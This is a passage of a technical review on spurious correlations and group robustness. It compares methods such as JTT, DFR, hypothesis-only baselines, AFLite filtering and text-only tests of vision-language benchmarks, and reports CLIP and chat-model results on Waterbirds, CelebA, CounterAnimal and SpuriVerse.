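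Pezeshki and colleagues object that relying on labelled validation data defeats the purpose of inferring groups, since anyone who has such data could use it to retrain a network's last layer. The comparison by Joshi and colleagues supports this objection. Last-layer retraining (DFR) beat JTT and EIIL on all five main datasets, with 90.6% on Waterbirds against 83.1% for JTT and 83.5% for EIIL. SPARE beat DFR only on Waterbirds, with 91.6%. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) also uses a few group labels to retrain only the last layer. It skips group inference, trains the features by ERM on data without group labels, and then applies group DRO to the last layer, using annotated examples that the features haven't been trained on.

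### Choosing a model without any group labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the group labels in both training and validation with the predictions of a biased classifier. They first train a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture. For Waterbirds, they instead use a network pretrained on ImageNet. They then freeze the network and fit a single linear layer to predict the class labels. This classifier is too simple to memorise the training set, so it keeps making mistakes on unusual examples.

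During training, they add a constant times log P(label | biased prediction) to the final model's score for each label. Suppose 85% of the pictures that the biased classifier calls "waterbird" are waterbirds. With a constant of 1, the adjustment for these pictures is log 0.85 = −0.16 for "waterbird" and log 0.15 = −1.90 for "landbird". If one of them shows a landbird, the model's own score for "landbird" must exceed its score for "waterbird" by more than 1.73 for the adjusted scores to favor the correct label. The model gains little from learning what the biased classifier already supplies. They remove the adjustment at test time.

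For validation, the method groups examples by their true label and the biased model's prediction, then selects the model with the best accuracy on the worst group (or the best average accuracy across groups, when there are many labels). It scored 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT with annotated validation data. The CelebA score varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

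This keeps the definition without requiring annotations. The validation score measures how well a model does where a simple classifier fails, so a legitimate feature that the simple classifier learns easily would mislead both training and validation. The score also depends on the quality of the biased classifier. On a set of corrupted small photographs, its correlation with the true balanced test accuracy was 0.82 when the biased classifier used the frozen network and 0.69 when it was an ordinary supervised network. An ordinary network may fit all the training data, in which case the score becomes plain accuracy.

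Tsirigotis and colleagues also built a harder test using photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The label is the object's shape, and some combinations of shape and colour never occur in training. With three colours per shape in training, their method averaged 80.5% over all combinations, while ERM scored 47.7%, JTT 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%. But further experiments showed that the gain came from the pretrained network and that the biased classifier was a poor substitute for the true colour labels in this test.

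A simpler rule uses the labels that every dataset already has. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to stop training if nobody has annotated the attribute. Choosing the point with the highest *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the label the model recognises least well, lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing by the true groups. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

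| Dataset | Cost of choosing by worst class | Cost of choosing by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The advantage is largest on the four datasets where SubpopBench lists class imbalance as a problem. On MetaShift, the only one of the six whose sole listed problem is a spurious correlation, the two rules differ by less than half a point. This makes sense because worst-class accuracy drops when a model neglects a rare label but can stay high when a model uses a shortcut. In the earlier example, one model is right on 98% of birds with matching backgrounds and 70% of the others, and a second model is right on 93% and 90%. If 95% of the validation pictures of each bird type have matching backgrounds, the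 worst-class accuracies are 96.6% and 92.9%, so the rule picks the first model, which relies on the background.

With evenly split backgrounds, as in the official Waterbirds validation set, the figures would be 84.0% and 91.5%, and the rule would pick the better model. A validation set can therefore provide group information even after its annotations are deleted. This probably helps explain why DFR, which retrains on validation data, beat every other method by more than 11 points on Waterbirds in SubpopBench's runs without attribute labels.

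Even with the worst-class rule, JTT did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets in those runs. It scored 71.2% on Waterbirds (69.1% for ERM), 48.3% on CelebA (57.6%), 65.1% on MultiNLI (66.4%) and 51.0% on CivilComments (63.2%). On average, JTT was 5 points worse than ERM, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported an average gain of 16 points on the same datasets with annotated validation data.

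## Can hard subsets replace attribute labels?

In natural language inference, the answer depends on how two sentences relate, so a model that sees only one of them shouldn't do much better than chance. Researchers can therefore look for shortcuts without naming any. They train a *partial-input baseline* on the hypothesis alone and call the test examples it gets right *easy*. The rest form the *hard subset*, which they use to score ordinary models. JTT's error set also comes from a weak model's mistakes, but JTT uses it for training rather than scoring.

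### Models that never see the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that counts the words and adjacent word pairs in a text. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypotheses alone, although the most common label covers only 34.3%. On MultiNLI the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. They scored three leading models of the time, which read both the premise and the hypothesis, separately on the test examples fastText had labelled correctly and those it had labelled incorrectly.

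| Model | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI: all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that copied fastText's answers would score 0% on the hard subset, which contains only examples fastText got wrong. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it did much more than rely on the cues fastText used. The hard examples could also be difficult for other reasons, which would contribute to the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard subsets.

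In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | How the pairs arose | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
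| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Converted from another language task | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | People labelled existing pairs | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | People labelled existing pairs | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from another language task | 57.5% | 61.1% |

The gains, as a percentage of the accuracy of always giving the most common label, are largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. Other procedures also leave cues. On SPR, the baseline beat the best reported result, which was 80.6%. In FN+, a program made some of the false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that doesn't fit, such as changing "That is the way the system works" to "That is the road the system works". A model can recognize that such a sentence is odd without seeing its premise.

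SciTail contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model might label using knowledge of biology. Poliak and colleagues accept that using background knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, even if it isn't in the spirit of the task. A hard subset can't distinguish using such knowledge from relying on an odd word, because it combines everything the baseline can exploit into one cue.

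### How the split differs from groups

The negation groups in MultiNLI depend on four words. A hypothesis-only baseline can use those words as well as vagueness, invented reasons and sentence length. In SNLI, for example, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. So a hard subset covers cues that nobody has listed, but a developer can't tell from a low score which cue caused the problem.

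The builders of a hard subset still have to decide which part of the input shouldn't be enough to predict the label. If they gave a baseline only the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and it always predicted the usual bird for each background, the hard subset would consist of the two minority groups. The ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues would score about 73% on it. CelebA has no obvious part to remove, because a face shows both hair colour and gender.

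The split between easy and hard examples also depends on the baseline. *FarsTail* (2020), a Persian inference dataset, comes with two baselines, one that uses only the hypothesis and one that uses only how much the two sentences overlap. Of the test examples, 32% are easy for both and 20% are hard for both. The remaining 48% are easy for one and hard for the other, so their status depends on which baseline a developer uses.

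Some researchers build the split from word patterns instead of a trained model. *HypoNLI* (2020) counts an example as hard only if every pattern in its hypothesis points to a wrong label, and leaves out examples with conflicting patterns. The sizes of its subsets depend on how the patterns are collected.

### Why selection can reverse a cue

Suppose a test set has 100 contradictions and 100 other pairs, and the only cue in the hypotheses is the word "never". The baseline predicts "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "never" and "other" if it doesn't.

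| | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with "never" | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Contradiction without "never" | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Other pair with "never" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other pair without "never" | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The baseline is right on 130 of the 200 pairs. In the full test set, 80% of the hypotheses with "never" are contradictions. In the hard subset, none of them are, and every hypothesis without the word is a contradiction. The correlation in the hard subset is therefore reversed and perfect, so a model that ignored the premise and applied the opposite rule would score 100% there and 35% on the full test set. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because that metric still includes the groups that fit the cue, and the model would get every pair in them wrong.

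The reversal also changes what an ordinary model's score means. Suppose two models both understand 80% of the pairs in every group. On the rest, one model guesses from "never" and the other guesses at random. The cue-guessing model scores 93% on the full test set, 100% on the easy subset and 80% on the hard one. The random-guessing model scores 90% on all three. If "never" were equally common in contradictions and other pairs, both models would score 90%. The cue-guessing model's score on the hard subset reveals the guessing, but it is lower than the model would get on a test where the cue was merely useless. The 2018 scores in the first table have the same problem if those models used the cues in the same way.

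### When the baseline fails but a shortcut remains

A partial-input baseline can't detect a pattern that depends on both parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case by adding a code letter to each SNLI sentence. If the premise has the letter A, then a B in the hypothesis means entailment, an F means contradiction and a D means neutral. Two other premise letters rearrange these meanings, so no single letter favours any label, and a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its letter. A model that sees both sentences can get the label from the two letters without understanding the sentences.

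They also found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A BERT model reached 70.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. That gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The training data contain several captions of a child smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about crying and labeled "contradiction".

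Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word seems useless to a person. One could object that cameras make smiling more likely, so the word is weak but real evidence. Either way, the pair counted as hard even though a model could solve it using one word of the premise.

Results on the SICK dataset are another reason for caution. The baseline of Poliak and colleagues found no predictive pattern and gave every example the most common label, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that negation, word overlap and the relation between general and specific terms strongly predict the labels.

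### When the baseline succeeds but the model reads everything

A strong hypothesis-only baseline shows that a model *could* ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models do in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. Moving her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

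A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong every time. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data and tested on 50 edited examples for each change of label.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
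| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average is 73%, so the model clearly used the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and it got only 21 of the 50 examples right when a neutral pair became an entailment. Neutral hypotheses often contain added details, which may have led the model to predict "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. The title's "they don't" is therefore too strong for that case. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea with automatic edits and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

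The method has an advantage over hard subsets because it compares a model's answers to the same hypothesis under two premises. This is like pasting one bird onto two backgrounds, except that the model's answer should change when the premise does.

### Wrong labels collect among the hard examples

Mislabelled examples collect in a hard subset, as they do in JTT's error set, because the weak model tends to disagree with wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the labels in a three-label test set are wrong at random, and the baseline picks the true label 67% of the time. It will agree with a wrong label only about 16% of the time, so most of the mislabelled examples end up in the hard subset. They make up about 7% of that subset and less than 1% of the easy one. A perfect model would score 99% on the easy examples and 93% on the hard ones.

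Unclear examples can also collect in hard subsets. *MERGE* (2025) looked at the 30 problems from SNLI and MultiNLI that every model it tested got wrong, and found that annotators had disagreed widely about 66% of them. In one, the premise is that a man and a woman sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote, but the book may not be their latest or even a novel.

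### Removing easy examples again and again

*Adversarial filtering* uses a model to remove easy examples from a dataset. One widely used version, AFLite, comes from *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of sentences in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the algorithm in general form:

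1. Train a network on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the network to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, as long as they exceed a threshold, and return to step 2. Stop when too few examples exceed it or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

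For WinoGrande the threshold was 75%, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), and 12,282 examples survived.

Repeating the steps matters because each removal changes which cues predict the label in the remaining data. On SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples in a single pass, and to 62.6% when they used AFLite, which repeats the removal. Randomly cutting the training data to the same size lowered accuracy only to 88.3%.

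The next table shows how much the results depend on the network that supplies the numbers in step 1. Each model was trained and tested on data that had gone through the same filter. ESIM is an older and weaker network than BERT or RoBERTa.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
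| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

A hypothesis-only baseline can't compare the two sentences, so it must succeed by some means other than the intended task. AFLite's classifiers usually use features of both sentences, so an example may be easy for them because those features capture what the sentences mean. In that case, the filter removes examples that are simply clear. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that models can learn useful facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. The ten-point drop in human accuracy suggests that AFLite removed some of these useful examples or kept many ambiguous ones.

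Filtering with AFLite does remove some real shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues tested models on HANS, a dataset where a model fails if it answers "entailment" just because the sentences share their words. On cases where the hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise, models trained on all of SNLI scored 28.2%, those trained on a random third scored 19.6%, and those trained on a third chosen by AFLite scored 46.3%. Other tests showed both small gains and small losses.

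AFLite has worked less well for comparing models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four evaluation sets with each of 18 models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filter. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter lost the most accuracy, and annotators had disagreed on too many of the surviving examples. A few doubtful labels can change which model ranks first when every score is close to chance.

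Filtering can also undo a better safeguard, which is to pair the questions. WinoGrande's original sentences came in twins that are nearly identical but have opposite answers, so most single words appear equally often with both answers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that AFLite often removed only one twin, and that slightly more than half of the remaining questions have no twin. A later system reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, despite what the paper calls little progress in commonsense reasoning. A filter makes a test hard for the models available at the time, but later models may use cues that those models missed.

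### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

The same test has become important for models that answer questions about images, where the partial input is the text of the question and its answer options. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures or videos. The models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy and often described pictures they had never received. These percentages include lucky guesses. With four options, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 31% of its accuracy.

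A trained baseline did even better. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared it with on the held-out test, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. They also found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A filter that uses such a prompt will therefore miss some questions the same model can answer from the text.

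*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used text-only tests to filter 18 benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. Five models answered each question eight times without the image. *MMGist* removed a question if more than half of the answers were right (80% for yes-or-no questions), which eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Averaging over 40 answers per question limits the role of luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of its questions. If five models guessed independently at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

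Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that nearly all models answered correctly when given the image, and searched the remaining 8,831 for faults. Human reviewers confirmed problems in 1,569 of them (18%), such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and unreliable scoring. Of the 695 questions in the original pool that all 12 test models had failed, 27.8% were faulty. This is direct evidence that errors are more common among hard examples, and a reason to check the labels after filtering.

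The 27 models ranked almost the same on the final set of 7,262 questions as on the original pool, with a rank correlation of 0.98, although their average scores were 20.3% lower. The models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, so their order was probably easy to preserve. A comparison of similar models might be less stable, as it was for Phang and colleagues.

Some of these shortcuts come from a model's general knowledge and others from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat this until every question has been scored. They then compare the result with the same model's score before this training.

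| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (depth, counting and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar (filtered to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |

VSI-Bench has strong patterns of its own; for example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". MMMU has few patterns that this model could learn, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, probably using knowledge from earlier training. An ordinary text-only test would reveal the problem in MMMU but understate the one in VSI-Bench, where a developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, without improving its vision.

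Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. For a model trained on similar questions, the score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The benefit of seeing the video therefore rose from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Brown and colleagues warn that removing questions can create new patterns. If the designers deleted most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", a model could learn to avoid that answer, just as it could learn to reverse the meaning of "never".

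Partial inputs other than text can also be enough to answer a question. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that are supposed to require several images. A single image was enough for 21.2% of them, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) studied questions about traffic videos. On one dataset, filtering by text-only answers did not produce a set of questions on which seeing the video helped, whatever the threshold, but filtering by a different signal did.

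The text-only tests can't detect a shortcut inside the image. A model that recognises ducks by the lake behind them would fail without the picture, so a question about the duck would pass the filter as one that requires vision. To find that shortcut, testers would have to separate the duck from the lake, which means deciding that the lake shouldn't count as evidence.

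## Does the definition still work when the training data is unknown?

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds training set, so they know how many of its images show waterbirds on land. Nobody can give that number for the training data of most large models now in use. These models first learn from huge collections of images and text, mostly from the web, in a stage called *pretraining*. Some collections are private, including the 400 million image-caption pairs that OpenAI used to train CLIP in 2021. Others, such as LAION, are public but have no labels for which bird appears on which background. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to annotate possible spurious features at that scale.

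Much of the group method still works when the training data is unknown. A tester can still form the groups and report the lowest accuracy, and the guarantee for group shifts still holds because it doesn't depend on the training mix.

When the training data is unknown, we can no longer claim that the attribute correlated with the label in training. We also can't tell which groups were the majority or weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training data. A model may do badly on waterbirds on land because its pretraining pictures showed waterbirds mostly on water, or because they included few waterbirds at all.

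Random assignment partly makes up for not knowing the training data. Backgrounds in Waterbirds were randomly assigned to birds, so if a model recognises waterbirds better over water, it is responding to the background, whatever its training data contained. A correlation in the pretraining data is a likely explanation, but it hasn't been confirmed. The attributes in CelebA were not randomly assigned, so a difference in accuracy between its groups could have other causes.

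Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, still define a spurious attribute as one that correlates with the label in the training distribution. But when they test 194 models trained on 24 datasets, they take the attributes from existing benchmarks rather than counting how often each attribute occurs with each label in those datasets.

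### Waterbirds and CelebA without further training

CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. To test CLIP *zero-shot*, meaning without training it on the task, the tester writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a waterbird". The predicted label is the one whose caption has numbers most similar to the picture's.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from *Clarify* (2024) and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025). A class prompt names only the label, and a group prompt also names the attribute, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land". ALIGN and AltCLIP are similar image-text models.

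| Model | Source | Waterbirds, class prompt | Waterbirds, group prompt | CelebA, class prompt | CelebA, group prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | *Clarify* | 27.3% | 10.4% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 26.5% | 25.4% | 27.0% | 66.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 54.2% | 46.4% | 55.0% | 53.4% |
| ALIGN | *Clarify* | 50.3% | 5.8% | 77.2% | 67.4% |
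| AltCLIP | *Clarify* | 35.8% | 29.4% | 79.7% | 79.0% |

The two papers report nearly the same worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds with a class prompt, but their worst-group accuracies on CelebA differ by 47 points. Their average accuracies on CelebA are much closer (80.6% and 85.9%), and the paper with the lower worst-group accuracy has the higher average. This would be expected if that paper's captions made the model answer "not blond" more often.

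A small change in a caption's wording can change the answers in a zero-shot test. Suppose a photograph of a blond man has a similarity of 0.22 to the "blond" caption and 0.23 to the other caption. If a tester rewords the second caption and its similarity to every picture falls by 0.02, the answer changes to "blond" for this man and for every other picture where the second caption led by less than 0.02. In ordinary training, the labelled examples set the boundary between the two answers, but in a zero-shot test it depends on the captions.

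Naming the background doesn't reliably help either. It lowered ALIGN's Waterbirds score to 5.8%. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) averaged the text representations of several captions for each label and found that keywords such as "ocean" raised both average and worst-group accuracy. The plain names of the backgrounds helped less, and keywords such as "bird" lowered worst-group accuracy.

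Some zero-shot mistakes may come from ambiguous class names. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which CLIP models strongly matched the wrong pictures to a class, and ambiguous names were a recurring cause ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). "Waterbird" could be similarly ambiguous, since a caption describes a whole picture and the word fits any bird beside a lake fairly well.

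The background still accounts for much of CLIP's weakness on Waterbirds. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024), one CLIP network had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1%. Removing the part of each picture's features that matched its background raised this to 75.2%. The same step raised a second network's accuracy from 35.7% to 55.5%, and DFR (last-layer retraining) raised it to 85.7%, so that network's features contained the necessary information. The procedure matters here too, since *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for CLIP's weakest Waterbirds group.

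### Chat models and newer image-text models

For models that answer questions in words, the prompt can define the label. In *SpurLens* (first titled *Seeing What's Not There*), Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked whether the picture contained a waterbird, in a prompt that listed the kinds of seabirds and waterfowl.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
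|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |

The worst group is landbirds on water for Qwen and Llama but waterbirds on land for LLaVA. One reason is that LLaVA's answers are mostly "no", while Llama's are "yes" for many landbirds even on land. Comparing groups with the same label shows the influence of the background more clearly. In every such comparison, accuracy is higher on the matching background, by 13 to 46 points.

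On CelebA, Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.6% of the blond men, above group DRO's 88.9% in 2019. Its worst group was non-blond women, at 74.8%. But it also labelled 18.3% of the non-blond men blond. If its error rates were the same on CelebA's training pictures, it would label about 13,600 men blond, and only about one in ten of them would have the blond tag. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the hair colour is often ambiguous where Qwen's answers differ from the tags, and they don't consider the remaining gender gap very meaningful.

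In the largest zero-shot comparison, from July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues tested open image-text models with up to 3.6 billion parameters on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where both the background and an added object can mislead a model. The best model on both, a version of Google's SigLIP, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Another model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.2% on UrbanCars.

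Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (a rank correlation of 0.48), but size and worst-group accuracy were almost uncorrelated on UrbanCars (0.05). The amount of training data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks (0.57 and 0.41). Because zero-shot scores depend on wording, the tests were repeated with 80 caption templates. The correlation with size on UrbanCars rose to 0.19, still the lowest among the three benchmarks.

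In comparisons where only model size changed, UrbanCars scores fell by an average of 4.2 points as models grew. This is weak evidence that increasing model size lowers scores, since 12 of the changes were positive and 13 negative. Most of the individual scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 test images per group. With that many, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

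### Has the model already seen the test pictures?

A pretrained model's training data may include the test images. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found older test sets in CLIP's training data. This overlap makes it hard to tell which test situations are new to the model.

It is an open question whether this affects Waterbirds and CelebA, and outsiders can't check when the training collection is private. A large web collection could easily include copies of CelebA's celebrity photographs, but their captions would more often give a name than a hair colour, so the training data wouldn't necessarily include the answer. The pasted Waterbirds images are less likely to appear with useful captions, but the original bird photographs might appear with the name of the species. A model trained on those could recognise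 the same bird on any background, and its smaller gap would then be a result of having trained on the photographs.

### CounterAnimal and the backgrounds that mislead CLIP

If nobody can count correlations in the training data, testers can start from a model's failures and look for attributes that might explain them. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal in this way:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and collected the 300–800 latest photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations.
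2. They removed poor pictures by hand and labelled the background of each remaining one as snow, grass, water and so on.
3. They measured the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on each combination of animal and background.
4. They kept animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5 points. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

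The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Whether a background is hard depends on the animal, since water is the easy background for black swans and the hard one for sea lions. The usual score is the difference in average accuracy between the easy and hard groups, rather than worst-group accuracy.

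The CLIP model used to choose the groups scored 67.1% on the easy ones and 37.0% on the hard ones. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 scored 85.4% and 70.3%. Two chat models, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5, had smaller drops of 8 and 10 points, but their accuracy on the easy groups was below 50% even though they had only 20 names to choose from instead of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the correlation between animals and backgrounds in LAION-5B. They used a search tool to retrieve up to 100 relevant pictures of each animal and counted the backgrounds. In the published counts, the easy background is more common for 36 of 44 animals. Polar bears, for example, appear with snow (easy) in 17 pictures and with grass (hard) in one. Arctic foxes are an exception, appearing with snow in 23 and with grass in 26. These counts show only how often each animal appears on a background. To know whether grass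 is evidence for a particular animal, one would also need to know how often other animals appear on it.

The hard pictures may also differ in more than their backgrounds. CLIP recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees, but a flying vulture has its wings spread and a perched one may be half hidden by branches. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) concludes that viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species explain the drops better than the background does. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tried to isolate the animal from its surroundings, the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two strong CLIP models hardly changed, so reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain them.

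The results on CounterAnimal and UrbanCars also support different training choices. On CounterAnimal, larger models had smaller drops and more data didn't reliably help. On UrbanCars, the amount of data mattered more than the size of the model. The results of both studies favour carefully filtered data, although the models trained on it often differ in other ways.

### SpuriVerse and questions that GPT-4o got wrong

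Yang, Lee and colleagues started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of them wrong. They then asked the model which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, and it selected 1,717 and suggested the misleading features. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these. In one example, an umbrella could lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is visible.

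They then tested each suggestion on generated pictures with the same correct answer, ten with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The 124 questions they kept are called *anchors*. SpuriVerse contains these anchors and a question for each of their ten misleading pictures, 1,364 questions in total.

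The table gives scores from June 2025 for some of the 15 models. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Anchors | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
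| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% on the anchors reflects the researchers' decision to keep only questions it had answered wrongly. It would have scored 0% if it had repeated every answer. It ranked third of the 15 models on the generated pictures but tied for last on the anchors. The other models are stronger evidence of a shared weakness, because they all scored below chance on the anchors even though the researchers did not use their answers in the initial selection.

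The step with generated pictures comes close to an experiment, but it uses only ten pictures per condition. If a feature has no effect and a model is right 70% of the time in both conditions, the difference will still reach 30 points in the expected direction about 11% of the time. With three such models making independent mistakes, at least one would reach it about 29% of the time. Some of the 124 features may therefore have been included by chance.

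SpuriVerse also widens the meaning of "spurious". An umbrella is reasonable evidence of rain, and a model's mistake is to rely on it over the visible sun. The benchmark also has a category for visual resemblance, such as when a model mistakes a mannequin for a person. A mannequin isn't an attribute that accompanies the label "person", so this kind of error doesn't fit the group-based definition.

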